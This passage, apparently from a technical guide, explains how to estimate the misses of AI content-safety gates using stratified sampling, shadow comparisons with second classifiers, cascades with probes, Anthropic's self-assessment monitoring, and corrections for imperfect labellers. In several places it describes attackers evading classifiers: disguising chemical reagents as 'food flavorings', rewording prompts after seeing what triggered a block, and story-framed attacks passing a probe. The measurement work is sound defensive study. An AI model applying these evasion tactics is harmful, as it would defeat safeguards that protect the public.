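The standard error is lowest when the sample is split in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means labelling about 2,840 high-scoring items and 7,160 low-scoring ones, which reduces the standard error to 96. The low-scoring group gets most of the labels because it is so large that even a very low miss rate affects the total. Although most of the misses are in the high-scoring group, labelling 9,000 items there and only 1,000 in the low-scoring group would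 raise the standard error to about 220, much worse than with simple random sampling.

### Why weighting keeps the estimate unbiased

Stratified sampling is a simple case of weighted sampling, in which every item can have its own chance of selection. An operator might give an item a 10% chance if its score is high and a 0.5% chance if its score is low. To correct for the unequal chances, the operator counts each miss found as one divided by its chance of selection, so a high-scoring miss counts as 10 misses and a low-scoring one as 200.

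A miss with a 0.5% chance of selection adds 200 to the estimate if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 0.5% × 200 = 1. Every other miss also adds 1 on average, so the average estimate equals the true number of misses. This estimator is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

For the estimate to be right on average, every allowed item must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for items that can't be sampled. Inaccurate scores make the estimate vary more from sample to sample, but it is still right on average.

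A targeted search can find misses, but its results can't be used to estimate how many there are in total. Singh and colleagues, for example, found 36 unsafe posts by searching a collection of 40 million posts and retrieving only the closest match to each of 336 labelled images. The rest of the collection had no chance of selection, so nobody can scale the 36 up to a total for Bluesky.

Liu shows that a weighted sample works best when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the probability that it violates the policy. An item 100 times as likely as another to violate the policy should therefore be 10 times as likely to enter the sample. At YouTube, weighting and grouping by score more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

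To use this rule, an operator must know what fraction of items at each score are violations, which it usually estimates from past samples. If those samples contained no violations at low scores, the estimate there may be zero. The operator would then stop sampling low-scoring items and never discover its mistake. Uploaders can also learn to make violating videos that get low scores, which makes past samples misleading.

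Liu's safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample, typically between 10% and 50%, at random, ignoring the scores. This also limits how much any single miss can add to the estimate. In the running example, with 10,000 labels, the limit would be about 200 if half the sample were drawn this way and about 1,000 if a tenth were.

Late reviews can bias the estimate even when the weights are correct. If violating videos take longer to review because they need additional checks, an estimate based on the finished reviews will be too low. Liu recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing. In the stratified example, one unfinished review of a low-scoring item could change the estimate by 190 misses.

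### Misses that the gate is confident about

In that example, reviewers have about a 77% chance of finding none of the 50 low-scoring misses. The estimate then averages 150 misses, which implies a recall of 84%. Finding one adds 190 misses, which raises the estimate to about 340 and lowers the implied recall to 70%. The estimate of misses is right on average, but hardly any sample gives the correct recall of 80%.

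The more common outcome, a low-scoring sample with no misses, also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The textbook formula then treats the low-scoring group's contribution as exactly zero, which gives a standard error of about 39 instead of 105 and an interval of roughly 74 to 226 misses. But by the rule of three, the low-scoring group alone could contain as many as about 570 misses. In Liu's simulation with 1,000 samples, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group contained no violations.

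Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, studied this problem at Waymo, which uses weighted samples to estimate how often its self-driving cars cause rare events such as traffic congestion. They first tested the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the events already found and measures how much the total varies. When events were very rare, its intervals missed the true rate almost every time, because resampling can't produce a kind of event that the original sample didn't contain.

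The alternative method multiplies each observed event's weight by a random number that averages one, adds up the results, and repeats this 10,000 times to get a range of totals. For the upper limit, it also includes one imaginary event to represent events the sample could have contained but didn't.

In the stratified example, if reviewers find 15 high-scoring misses and no low-scoring ones, the method gives an interval of 84 to about 850 misses when the imaginary miss is weighted at 190. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 90%. For the simple random sample with two misses, the same method gives the earlier range of 24 to 721. Stratifying raises the lower limit but doesn't reduce the upper one, because the operator still knows very little about the low-scoring group.

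The gate's own scores are least useful for finding the misses it scored lowest. If all 200 misses had been in the low-scoring group, splitting the labels equally between the groups would have given a standard error of 195, against 141 for a simple random sample. Labelling more low-scoring items helps, and so does ranking items by a signal other than the gate's score. On Bluesky, the 14 unsafe posts that scored highly only on concepts the rules ignore would have had a low chance of selection if posts were sampled by the scores the rules use. Sampling by scores for the ignored concepts would have raised that chance, but it would also have selected many harmless posts.

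### A simulation with 1.7 million comments

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on the keyword filter described earlier, which found only a third of the toxic comments. At least ten people had already labelled each comment in the CivilComments dataset, so the researchers knew that 4.1% of the comments the filter allowed were toxic. They hid the labels and revealed them one at a time, as if a reviewer were supplying each one, until they could estimate that share to within 20%. That margin would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

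Simple random sampling needed 2,247 labels. For the stratified version, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, to score the comments, then divided them into eight equal groups by score. They labelled 50 comments from each group as a pilot to estimate how much the labels varied within each group, and distributed the remaining labels accordingly. This took about 940 labels, less than half as many as simple random sampling. Using a much simpler model based only on individual words reduced the number to about 1,240.

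Some designs did no better than simple random sampling, and using too many groups wasted labels on the pilots. With perfect knowledge of the best groups and the best split, RoBERTa's scores would have reduced the requirement to 353 labels, so there is room for better methods.

The saving might be smaller for a typical gate. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what the filter allowed, about 200 times the 0.02% rate in the running example. At that lower rate, a pilot of 400 labels would usually contain no misses, and the operator would learn nothing about how to distribute the remaining labels. The operator would need a much larger pilot or results from earlier samples.

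Wei and colleagues also tried the method on six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up. They labelled 400 comments from each forum and calculated that stratifying would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the scoring model on a different forum.

The paper's confidence intervals for Reddit appear to be far too narrow. On r/legaladvice, 6 of the 400 comments (1.5%) were personal attacks, and the paper gives an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. That is a margin of error of about 17% of the estimate, but the paper calculates that even a 20% margin would require about 5,000 labels. Treating the 400 comments as a simple random sample gives an exact interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%, which would put recall between about 70% and 93%, compared with the paper's 81% to 86%. Both recall ranges assume that moderators removed only personal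 attacks, so true recall is probably lower.

### Pinterest's daily samples

Dobi and colleagues describe the weighted sampling that Pinterest has used for more than a year to make its daily estimates. Each estimate is close to a false omission rate counted in views, since people mostly see content that the company's enforcement has allowed. It doesn't directly give recall, because nobody knows how many views the blocked content would have had.

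Each item's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵞ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and is never used as a label. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. An item with 1,000 views and a score of 0.5 has a weight of about 500, while one with the same views and a score of 0.01 has a weight of about 10. The first item is 50 times as likely to be sampled, so the estimate counts the second 50 times as heavily if it is selected.

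The small constant ε gives even items with a score of zero some chance of selection. Items that don't have a score yet can receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they also stay in the pool.

Pinterest labels the selected items with a language model that reads text and images and follows a policy prompt reviewed by experts. Before launching a measurement, the company compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. Afterwards, it keeps sending a random part of each sample to human reviewers. The company says the model costs about 95% less per label than human review and labels about 100 times as many items.

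Pinterest's samples typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, and its whole system processes over a million items a day. At that scale, the 480,000 labels in the running example are practical. But when violations are this rare, the model's false alarms can outnumber the real misses, so the estimate may need a correction for labelling errors.

In the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues report, using scores made the share of violating items in the sample 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as it was when sampling by views alone. The results come from live traffic, though the company keeps the actual rates confidential. Finding more violating items doesn't guarantee a proportionally better estimate, because items that the scores make less likely to be selected get more weight when they do appear.

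Dobi and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and 10,000 labels per sample. They varied γ, the exponent on the score. The effective sample size in the table is the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative as the weighted sample.

| γ | Violating share of the sample | Effective sample size | Width of the confidence interval |
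|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores ignored) | 0.5% | not given | about 1.9 times the width at γ = 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 4,300 | baseline |
| 2 | not given | about 800 | about 15% narrower |
| 4 | 20% | about 100 | 2.9 times as wide |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the estimate was less precise than if the operator had ignored the scores. A few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated every estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that produces enough violating items.

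Worse scores did much less damage. In another simulation, the scores became progressively less able to separate violating items from permitted ones, while γ stayed at 1. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the confidence interval became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with severely degraded ones.

The floor did not prevent the failure at γ = 4, because it was only one in a million. An item scored 0.05 was still about 90,000 times less likely to be selected than an item scored 0.9 with the same number of views. A floor this small keeps the estimate unbiased in theory, but an operator could sample daily for years before such a low-scoring item appeared. Drawing at least a tenth of the sample without using scores, as in Liu's approach, would have prevented such extreme weights.

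## How is a gate compared with a stricter second model on live traffic?

A second classifier that scores items separately from the gate may flag harmful items that the gate scored near zero. In a shadow comparison, the operator runs this second model on live traffic and records its results, but only the gate's results determine what goes through. Reviewers then start with the items where the two models disagree.

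### The procedure

After the gate makes its decision as usual, the operator copies the item to a queue, along with any other information the gate had. The operator should do this immediately, because users edit and delete posts. If the gate stops a chatbot's reply partway, only part of the reply is left to compare, and if it blocks the prompt, there is no reply. Allowed items, which include all the misses, don't have this problem.

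The second model works through the queue with nobody waiting for its answer, so it can take minutes over an item, and a crash doesn't interrupt traffic. The log should record a crash as "no verdict". If the software records it as "allow", every outage will make the two models appear to agree more than they do. The log should also record "no verdict" whenever the gate fails to return one, so that a gap like the one The Next Web reported in Anthropic's contractor traffic appears as a long run of missing verdicts.

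For each item, the operator stores both models' verdicts, scores and versions, along with the thresholds and the policy version. If the second model is a general-purpose language model following written instructions, those instructions count as part of its version. Without the versions, the operator couldn't tell whether disagreements doubled because the gate got worse, the policy changed or someone reworded the instructions. The stored scores also let an analyst test a different threshold on past items without rerunning either model.

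Each item falls into one of four cells according to the two models' verdicts. The operator draws a random sample from each cell and mixes the samples. Reviewers label the items against the written policy without knowing either model's verdict.

### What each cell can show

Suppose a second model flags 3,100 of the running example's 1,000,000 items, and 930 of those are violating. The operator gets the item counts in this table automatically, but has to estimate the violating counts from the reviewers' labels.

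| | Second model flags | Second model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 1,100 items, 780 violating | 400 items, 20 violating |
| Gate allows | 2,000 items, 150 violating | 996,500 items, 50 violating |

Most of the misses are among the 2,000 items that the gate allowed and the second model flagged. Reviewers find a miss in about one of every 13 of these items, compared with one in 5,000 among allowed items generally. Until someone reads them, these items are only candidates. An operator that treated all of the second model's decisions as correct would count 2,000 misses instead of 200 and calculate the gate's recall as 1,100 ÷ 3,100, or 35%, when it is actually 80%.

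The 996,500 items that both models allowed contain another 50 misses. The comparison doesn't show which items these are, so reviewers can find them only by random sampling. If reviewers read all 2,000 disagreements and a random 8,000 of the items both models allowed, the standard error of the estimated total is about 79 misses, all of it from the items both models allowed. The best split of 10,000 labels by gate score gave a standard error of 96, so adding the second model reduces it by only about 18%.

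The gate was wrong to block most of the 400 items that only it blocked, so the comparison can also give the operator reasons to loosen the gate. However, 20 of those items were violating, and the supposedly stricter model would have let them through, which is one reason not to use its verdicts as reference labels.

The 1,100 items that both models blocked can't include any misses, but 320 of them are wrong blocks, since two models can misread a policy in the same way. Reviewers still need to sample this cell because the operator needs the number of correct blocks, 780, to calculate the gate's recall, which is (780 + 20) ÷ (780 + 20 + 150 + 50), or 80%.

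### What "stricter" means

A second model can be stricter because it has a lower threshold, a broader policy, more computation or more context. Disagreement with the gate is good evidence of a miss only in some of these cases.

The easiest stricter model to build is the gate itself with a lower threshold. The two versions disagree only on items that scored between the thresholds, which the operator could have looked up in the gate's log. A violating item that scored near zero passes under both thresholds, so the comparison misses it.

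Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. If an operator used loose mode as the gate and strict mode as the second model, the two modes would disagree on every controversial item and no others.

The Qwen team uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose standards apply. Disagreements between the two modes over such content are therefore misses only if the operator's policy forbids it. In that case, most of them are misses, and the operator should probably have been using strict mode. A harmful item that Qwen3Guard wrongly labels safe passes in both modes.

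If the second model has a broader policy than the gate, some of their disagreements won't be misses by the gate. In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. It doesn't intend to block all four, because it wants people to be able to scan their own code for vulnerabilities. A second model instructed to flag anything useful to a hacker would flag those requests too. If they made up 1% of traffic, they would add about 10,000 disagreements per million items, and reviewers would have to separate them from the real misses.

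The operator can avoid most of this by giving the second model the same policy as the gate. The operator can also ask the second model which rule an item breaks, and discard flags for rules the gate doesn't enforce.

A disagreement deserves more weight when the second model uses more computation. If a larger model applies the same policy to the same text and reaches a different answer, the gate may well have made a mistake. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that classifiers used for offline monitoring, which checks conversations outside the real-time path, can outperform real-time ones "because they are not subject to the same latency and computation constraints". Anthropic also planned to run these classifiers on its bug bounty systems, where it pays people to get past the gate, to see how well the classifiers identify the people who succeed.

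A more capable model isn't always stricter, though. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave several Google models the same instructions for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash on all five attack sets. On short, direct requests, Pro missed 16% and Flash missed 9%. Pro also raised fewer false alarms on all four sets of harmless prompts. An operator that uses Flash as its gate and Pro as its second model might therefore learn more about wrong blocks than about misses. The operator could reword Pro's instructions so that it flags more prompts, and check the result on labelled items before relying on it.

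Extra context can reveal misses that a larger model wouldn't find. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which sounds harmless to a classifier that reads only the reply. They compared a system that checked prompts and replies separately with one that read the reply alongside the prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the separate checks and 2 in 226,000 on the combined one, or roughly half as many per attempt. (The combined system also used a larger model to check replies, so the extra context may not deserve all the credit.)

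Because it runs later, a second model can also use information that didn't exist when the gate decided. It can read a whole conversation after it ends, or take into account that the operator later banned the account for fraud. Suppose someone asks how a bank's login page works and, ten messages later, asks for a copy of the page to steal passwords. Allowing the first message was correct. If the gate also allows the later one, a count of missed messages should include only the later one, even if a second model that read the whole conversation flagged both.

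To find out why the models disagree about an item, the operator can rerun the second model on only the information the gate had. If it still flags the item, the gate probably misjudged it; otherwise, the gate probably lacked information. Retraining the gate on that first message as an example of a violation could make it block innocent questions about banks.

### Why a cascade isn't a shadow comparison

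Many gates already contain a second model, but it may not provide a usable comparison. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute looks at everything, and one that needs more looks only at what the first passes on. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes studying cascades in which a low-compute filter removes inputs that are "almost certainly safe" before a stronger model processes the rest.

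Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the cheap classifier. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The model produces those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Two thresholds determine what happens to each prompt:

| Probe's score | What happens |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | The prompt passes, and the language model never receives it |
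| Between the thresholds | The language model decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | The system flags the prompt |

In tests, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The error bars were wide, and the error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. Still, this looks like a good way to build a gate.

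A cascade is a poor way to find the gate's misses, because an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash for comparison. On test attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, the probe missed 42% using a single threshold, and Flash missed 21%. In a cascade, some of the attacks the probe missed would score between the two thresholds and go to Flash, and the rest would pass. The researchers could count the errors because their test prompts were labeled. A live cascade would log only a low score for each attack that passed this way.

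The log may even make the first classifier look too cautious. In a later version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. A team trying to save money could take that as a reason to escalate less. Any evidence for escalating more would be in the other 94.5% of traffic, which the second stage didn't check.

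For an earlier cascade, the same researchers set the first stage's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming. This is sensible, but it protects less against kinds of attack the red-teamers hadn't thought of.

An operator can add a shadow comparison to a cascade by sending the second stage a random share of what the first stage passed. At the 5.5% escalation rate, adding 1% of the passed traffic would increase the second stage's workload by about 17%. If 80 of the running example's 200 misses were in the passed traffic, that 1% would contain about one of them on average. A 10% share would contain about eight, but it would raise the second stage's workload to about 2.7 times the original.

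### Anthropic's self-assessment study

Another way to limit compute is to make the second model efficient enough to run on all traffic. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's self-assessment, in which the model that wrote a reply also checks the conversation. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

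This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate safety models. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

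To train Claude for this, Anthropic first had it imitate example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was given the full safety rules. Anthropic then trained Claude in simulated conversations, rewarding it for formatting answers correctly, catching violations, naming the right category and subcategory, recording refusals correctly, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

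At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier (a model working from written instructions) flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It therefore flagged fewer than 78% of the rest, perhaps because more of them were borderline.

These percentages measure agreement with another model, not recall. In the four-cell layout, self-assessment is the gate and the stronger classifier is the second model. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, 700 of them correctly, and misses another 300 violations. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000. Those 780 could include as few as 480 violations, if all 300 of the stronger classifier's false alarms are among them, or as many as all 700. Self-assessment may also have caught some, all or none of the 300 violations that the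 stronger classifier missed. Its true recall, out of 1,000 violations in total, could therefore be anything from 48% to 100%.

The lower part of that range seems more likely because, according to 凤凰网, self-assessment shares the blind spots of the model it learned from. If the gate caught 78% of the 700 violations and very few of the other 300, its recall would be a little over 55%.

The 1% false-positive rate is also measured against the stronger classifier. In this example it amounts to about 10,000 conversations, far more than the 780 that both methods flagged. Some of those 10,000 could be violations that only self-assessment caught, and estimating how many requires reading a sample.

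Self-assessment learned more than a list of forbidden topics. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, the share of violations it caught in the missing category barely fell. It also improved with model size. Across four sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, so a small model may not work as a cheap second model even if a large one does.

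Self-assessment flags conversations that may break the usage policy, including those in which Claude refused a harmful request, so a flagged conversation is not necessarily one that a gate missed. A gate for biological weapons, for example, covers only part of that policy. To look for that gate's misses, an operator would start with flagged conversations about biology in which Claude complied.

According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment as a gate to block attacks in real time reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and reword it. This is another reason to run a second model silently. Every night, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation, and it sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

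One customer using Claude through the API was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Customers like this make rates hard to estimate, because the number of misses could rise sharply when one arrives and fall when it leaves, even though the gate hasn't changed. Counting both the misses and the accounts with at least one confirmed miss makes this easier to notice.

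### A shadow deployment that measured flags

Companies also use shadow runs to find out how often a new gate would interrupt people. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic researchers reported for the original system in 2025.

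Their own table shows a smaller improvement. The last-generation system they tested flagged 0.073%, so the new system flagged about a third less. The table also includes the two intermediate designs.

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier for prompt and reply | 0.038% | 2 | 0.009 |
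| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 0.005 |

The last-generation system refused the most traffic and was also the easiest to break. The final system refused more than the two intermediate ones, but attackers found fewer ways through it. This ranking could be partly luck because attackers found so few vulnerabilities, and the researchers changed the target questions and rewards during the study. Refusal rates, like any block rates, don't count misses, so they could not have shown which system missed the least.

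Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its summary of the paper, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused, whether or not they are harmless. If violating queries are extremely rare, the two rates will be almost the same. But reviewers would have to check the flagged queries to establish that every flag is a false alarm.

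An operator who wants to learn about misses from a month like this one would record the old gate's verdicts alongside the new one's. Exchanges that the old gate allowed and the new one flagged are possible misses by the old gate. Exchanges that only the old gate flagged are also worth reading before the switch, because they include violations that the new gate would miss.

### All the traffic or a sample

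Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running a service. Running the same model on a random 1% of traffic would add about 1% to the cost. Whether that sample is large enough depends on how much traffic there is.

In the running example, misses make up 0.02% of allowed items, and the second model flags three-quarters of them. An operator would need to run the second model on about 667,000 allowed items to collect 100 misses in the disagreement cell. That is about two-thirds of a day's traffic for a service with a million items a day, but less than 1% for one with 100 million.

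Reviewers would have to read only about 1,300 disagreements to find those 100 misses, while finding about as many in a simple random sample of allowed items takes roughly 480,000 labels. However, reviewing disagreements finds only the misses that the second model flags. The operator still has to sample the items that both models allowed to estimate the rest.

An operator could also run a lightweight check, something like self-assessment, on all traffic, then run a larger model on whatever the check flags and on a random 1% of the remainder. If the check adds 2% to the service's compute and flags about 1% of traffic, and the larger model uses as much compute per request as the service itself, the two together add about 4%. When calculating the rate, the operator counts each miss from the random 1% as 100 misses.

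Sampling works less well for finding the people responsible for violations. A 1% sample of conversations would include about 1,000 violating ones from a customer with 100,000, but would have about a 95% chance of including none from a customer with five.

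## When the two models disagree, how often is the stricter one right?

When the gate allows an item and a stricter second model flags it, the second model is often wrong. In the last example, it was right about only 150 of the 2,000 allowed items it flagged. A model that scores well on a test set can do much worse on live traffic, because so few allowed items are violations.

### Two hundred misses among a million items

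Suppose a different second model catches 95% of the gate's misses and wrongly flags 1% of permitted items, the false-positive rate at which Anthropic reported its self-assessment results. In the running example, the gate allowed 998,500 items, including 200 misses. The second model flags 190 of those misses and 9,983 permitted items, so only 1.9% of its 10,173 flags are correct.

Perfect recall would raise that share only to 2.0%. A lower false-positive rate makes far more difference:

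| False-positive rate | Permitted items wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are real misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,983 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 998 | 16% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 66% |

A small test set can't distinguish these rates. If the model wrongly flags none of 300 harmless test items, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

Even at 1.9%, the flags are worth reading, since misses are over 90 times as common among them as among allowed items generally.

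### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and worked out how to correct for the test's errors.

For the gate, let θ be the share of allowed items that are misses, r the second model's recall on those misses, and f its false-positive rate. The share of allowed items it flags, p, is made up of correct flags and wrong ones:

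p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, p is 10,173 ÷ 998,500, or 1.0188%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.0188%, and dividing by 0.94 gives 0.02%, which matches the actual 200 misses.

The estimated number of misses depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. With the same 10,173 flags, the estimate is only about 94 if f is 1.01%, and about minus 12 if f is 1.02%. Recall matters much less. If it were 85% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise only to 224.

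For rare violations, the second model's wrong flags matter more than its misses. Dobi and colleagues reached the same conclusion at Pinterest. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false, whereas missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by only about a tenth. They therefore try to write instructions for their labelling model that minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

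### How well the operator must know the false-positive rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate r and f from a calibration set, a collection of items that both people and the model have labelled. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ (r − f)²

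Here n is the number of items the second model checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of permitted and violating items in the calibration set. Suppose the set contains 10,000 permitted items and 100 violating ones. The three terms then contribute these standard errors to the running example:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the number of flags | 107 misses |
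| False-positive rate, estimated from 10,000 permitted items | 1,060 misses |
| Recall, estimated from 100 violating items | 5 misses |

An operator would get a better estimate of total misses by ignoring the second model and counting the misses in a random sample of 10,000 allowed items. That estimate has a standard error of 141 misses. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million labels, nearly four times the example's total traffic.

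The correction is more practical when what you're measuring is common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, yet about 200 calibration labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That precision may be good enough for measuring a chatbot's accuracy, but it is useless for estimating a rate of 0.02%.

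*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, meaning that the judge barely outperforms chance. In the running example, r − f is a comfortable 0.94, and the problem is instead that p − f is tiny.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often language models recommend titles that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

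*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to detect similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaced negative estimates with zero. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but it would inflate a long-run average. If an operator did this with a new calibration set of 10,000 permitted items every day, its estimates would average about 530 misses a day instead of 200.

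Pinterest normally reports its model's measurements uncorrected. It corrects them when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels grows large enough to look like a real trend. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 98% of the measured violation rate.

The operator can also make the second model less strict. If a higher threshold cuts the model's recall to 60% and its false-positive rate to 0.05%, it flags 120 misses and 499 permitted items. Then 19% of its flags are correct, and the standard error from chance variation in the flags falls from 107 misses to about 41. A model that detects 60% of the misses can therefore give a better estimate of their number than one that detects 95%, provided the operator knows its recall roughly.

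### Why reviewing only the disagreements biases the result

The operator can have people read a random sample of the flagged items instead of estimating the false-positive rate. A sample of 1,000 of the 10,173 flags would contain about 19 misses. Scaling that up to all the flags gives an estimate of 190 misses, with a standard error of about 41. This requires a tenth as many labels as the calibration set.

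An operator who settles the disagreements and assumes that both models are right whenever they agree is using what medical researchers call discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. The researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, argued that this method exaggerates the new test's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), even if the third test is perfect. The researchers Hadgu criticised had used it to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia.

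In the four-cell example from the shadow comparison, the gate and the second model disagree on 2,400 items, and reviewers label all of them correctly. The operator then assumes that all 1,100 items both models flagged are violating and that all 996,500 items both passed are permitted.

| | True value | After reviewing only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Violating items blocked | 800 | 1,120 |
| Misses | 200 | 150 |
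| Wrong blocks | 700 | 380 |
| Recall | 80% | 88% |
| Precision | 53% | 75% |

The gate looks better on every measure, although nobody mislabelled anything. The operator has counted 320 wrong blocks as correct because the second model made the same mistake, and has overlooked the 50 harmful items that both models passed.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* specifically addresses the practice of using a third test to settle only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example, a new test and an older one disagree about nine of 220 people. After a third test settles those nine, the new test appears to have detected 45 of 46 ill people, or 98%. It actually detected 44 of 51, or 86%, because both tests missed the same six ill people and wrongly diagnosed the same healthy person.

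Settling disagreements can turn them into agreements but leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the apparent agreement can only rise. FDA points out that settling them by coin flip would raise it too. In the four-cell example, flipping a coin for each of the 2,400 disagreements would remove about half of them.

In a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu disputed a claim that the method's estimates of specificity show little appreciable bias. The four-cell example partly supports both views. The gate's specificity rises only from 99.93% to 99.96%, but the number of wrong blocks falls by almost half.

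Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that discrepant analysis usually makes a test look better than it is. Some laboratories still use it to recalculate their results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after the disagreements were retested, though more than half of them remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the retest results without changing the original performance figures, which is safer.

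Letting a third language model settle the disagreements is also risky. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes studies that compared a DNA-based test with conventional methods, then used other DNA-based tests to settle the differences. Those other tests were likely to favour the original DNA-based test because they worked the same way. A third language model may similarly be biased towards the second, especially if both come from the same developer.

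### Reviewing some of the agreements too

The FDA's remedy is to check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust for the different sampling rates. In the four-cell example, reviewers could read all 2,400 disagreements, a tenth of the items both models flagged, and a hundredth of those that both passed.

| Cell | Items reviewed | Violating items found, on average | Weight | Estimated violating items |
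|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 110 | 78 | 10 | 780 |
| Only the gate flags | 400 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Only the second model flags | 2,000 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Both pass | 9,965 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

Without the weights, the operator would calculate recall as 98 ÷ 248.5, or 39%. With them, the average counts give the correct 80%.

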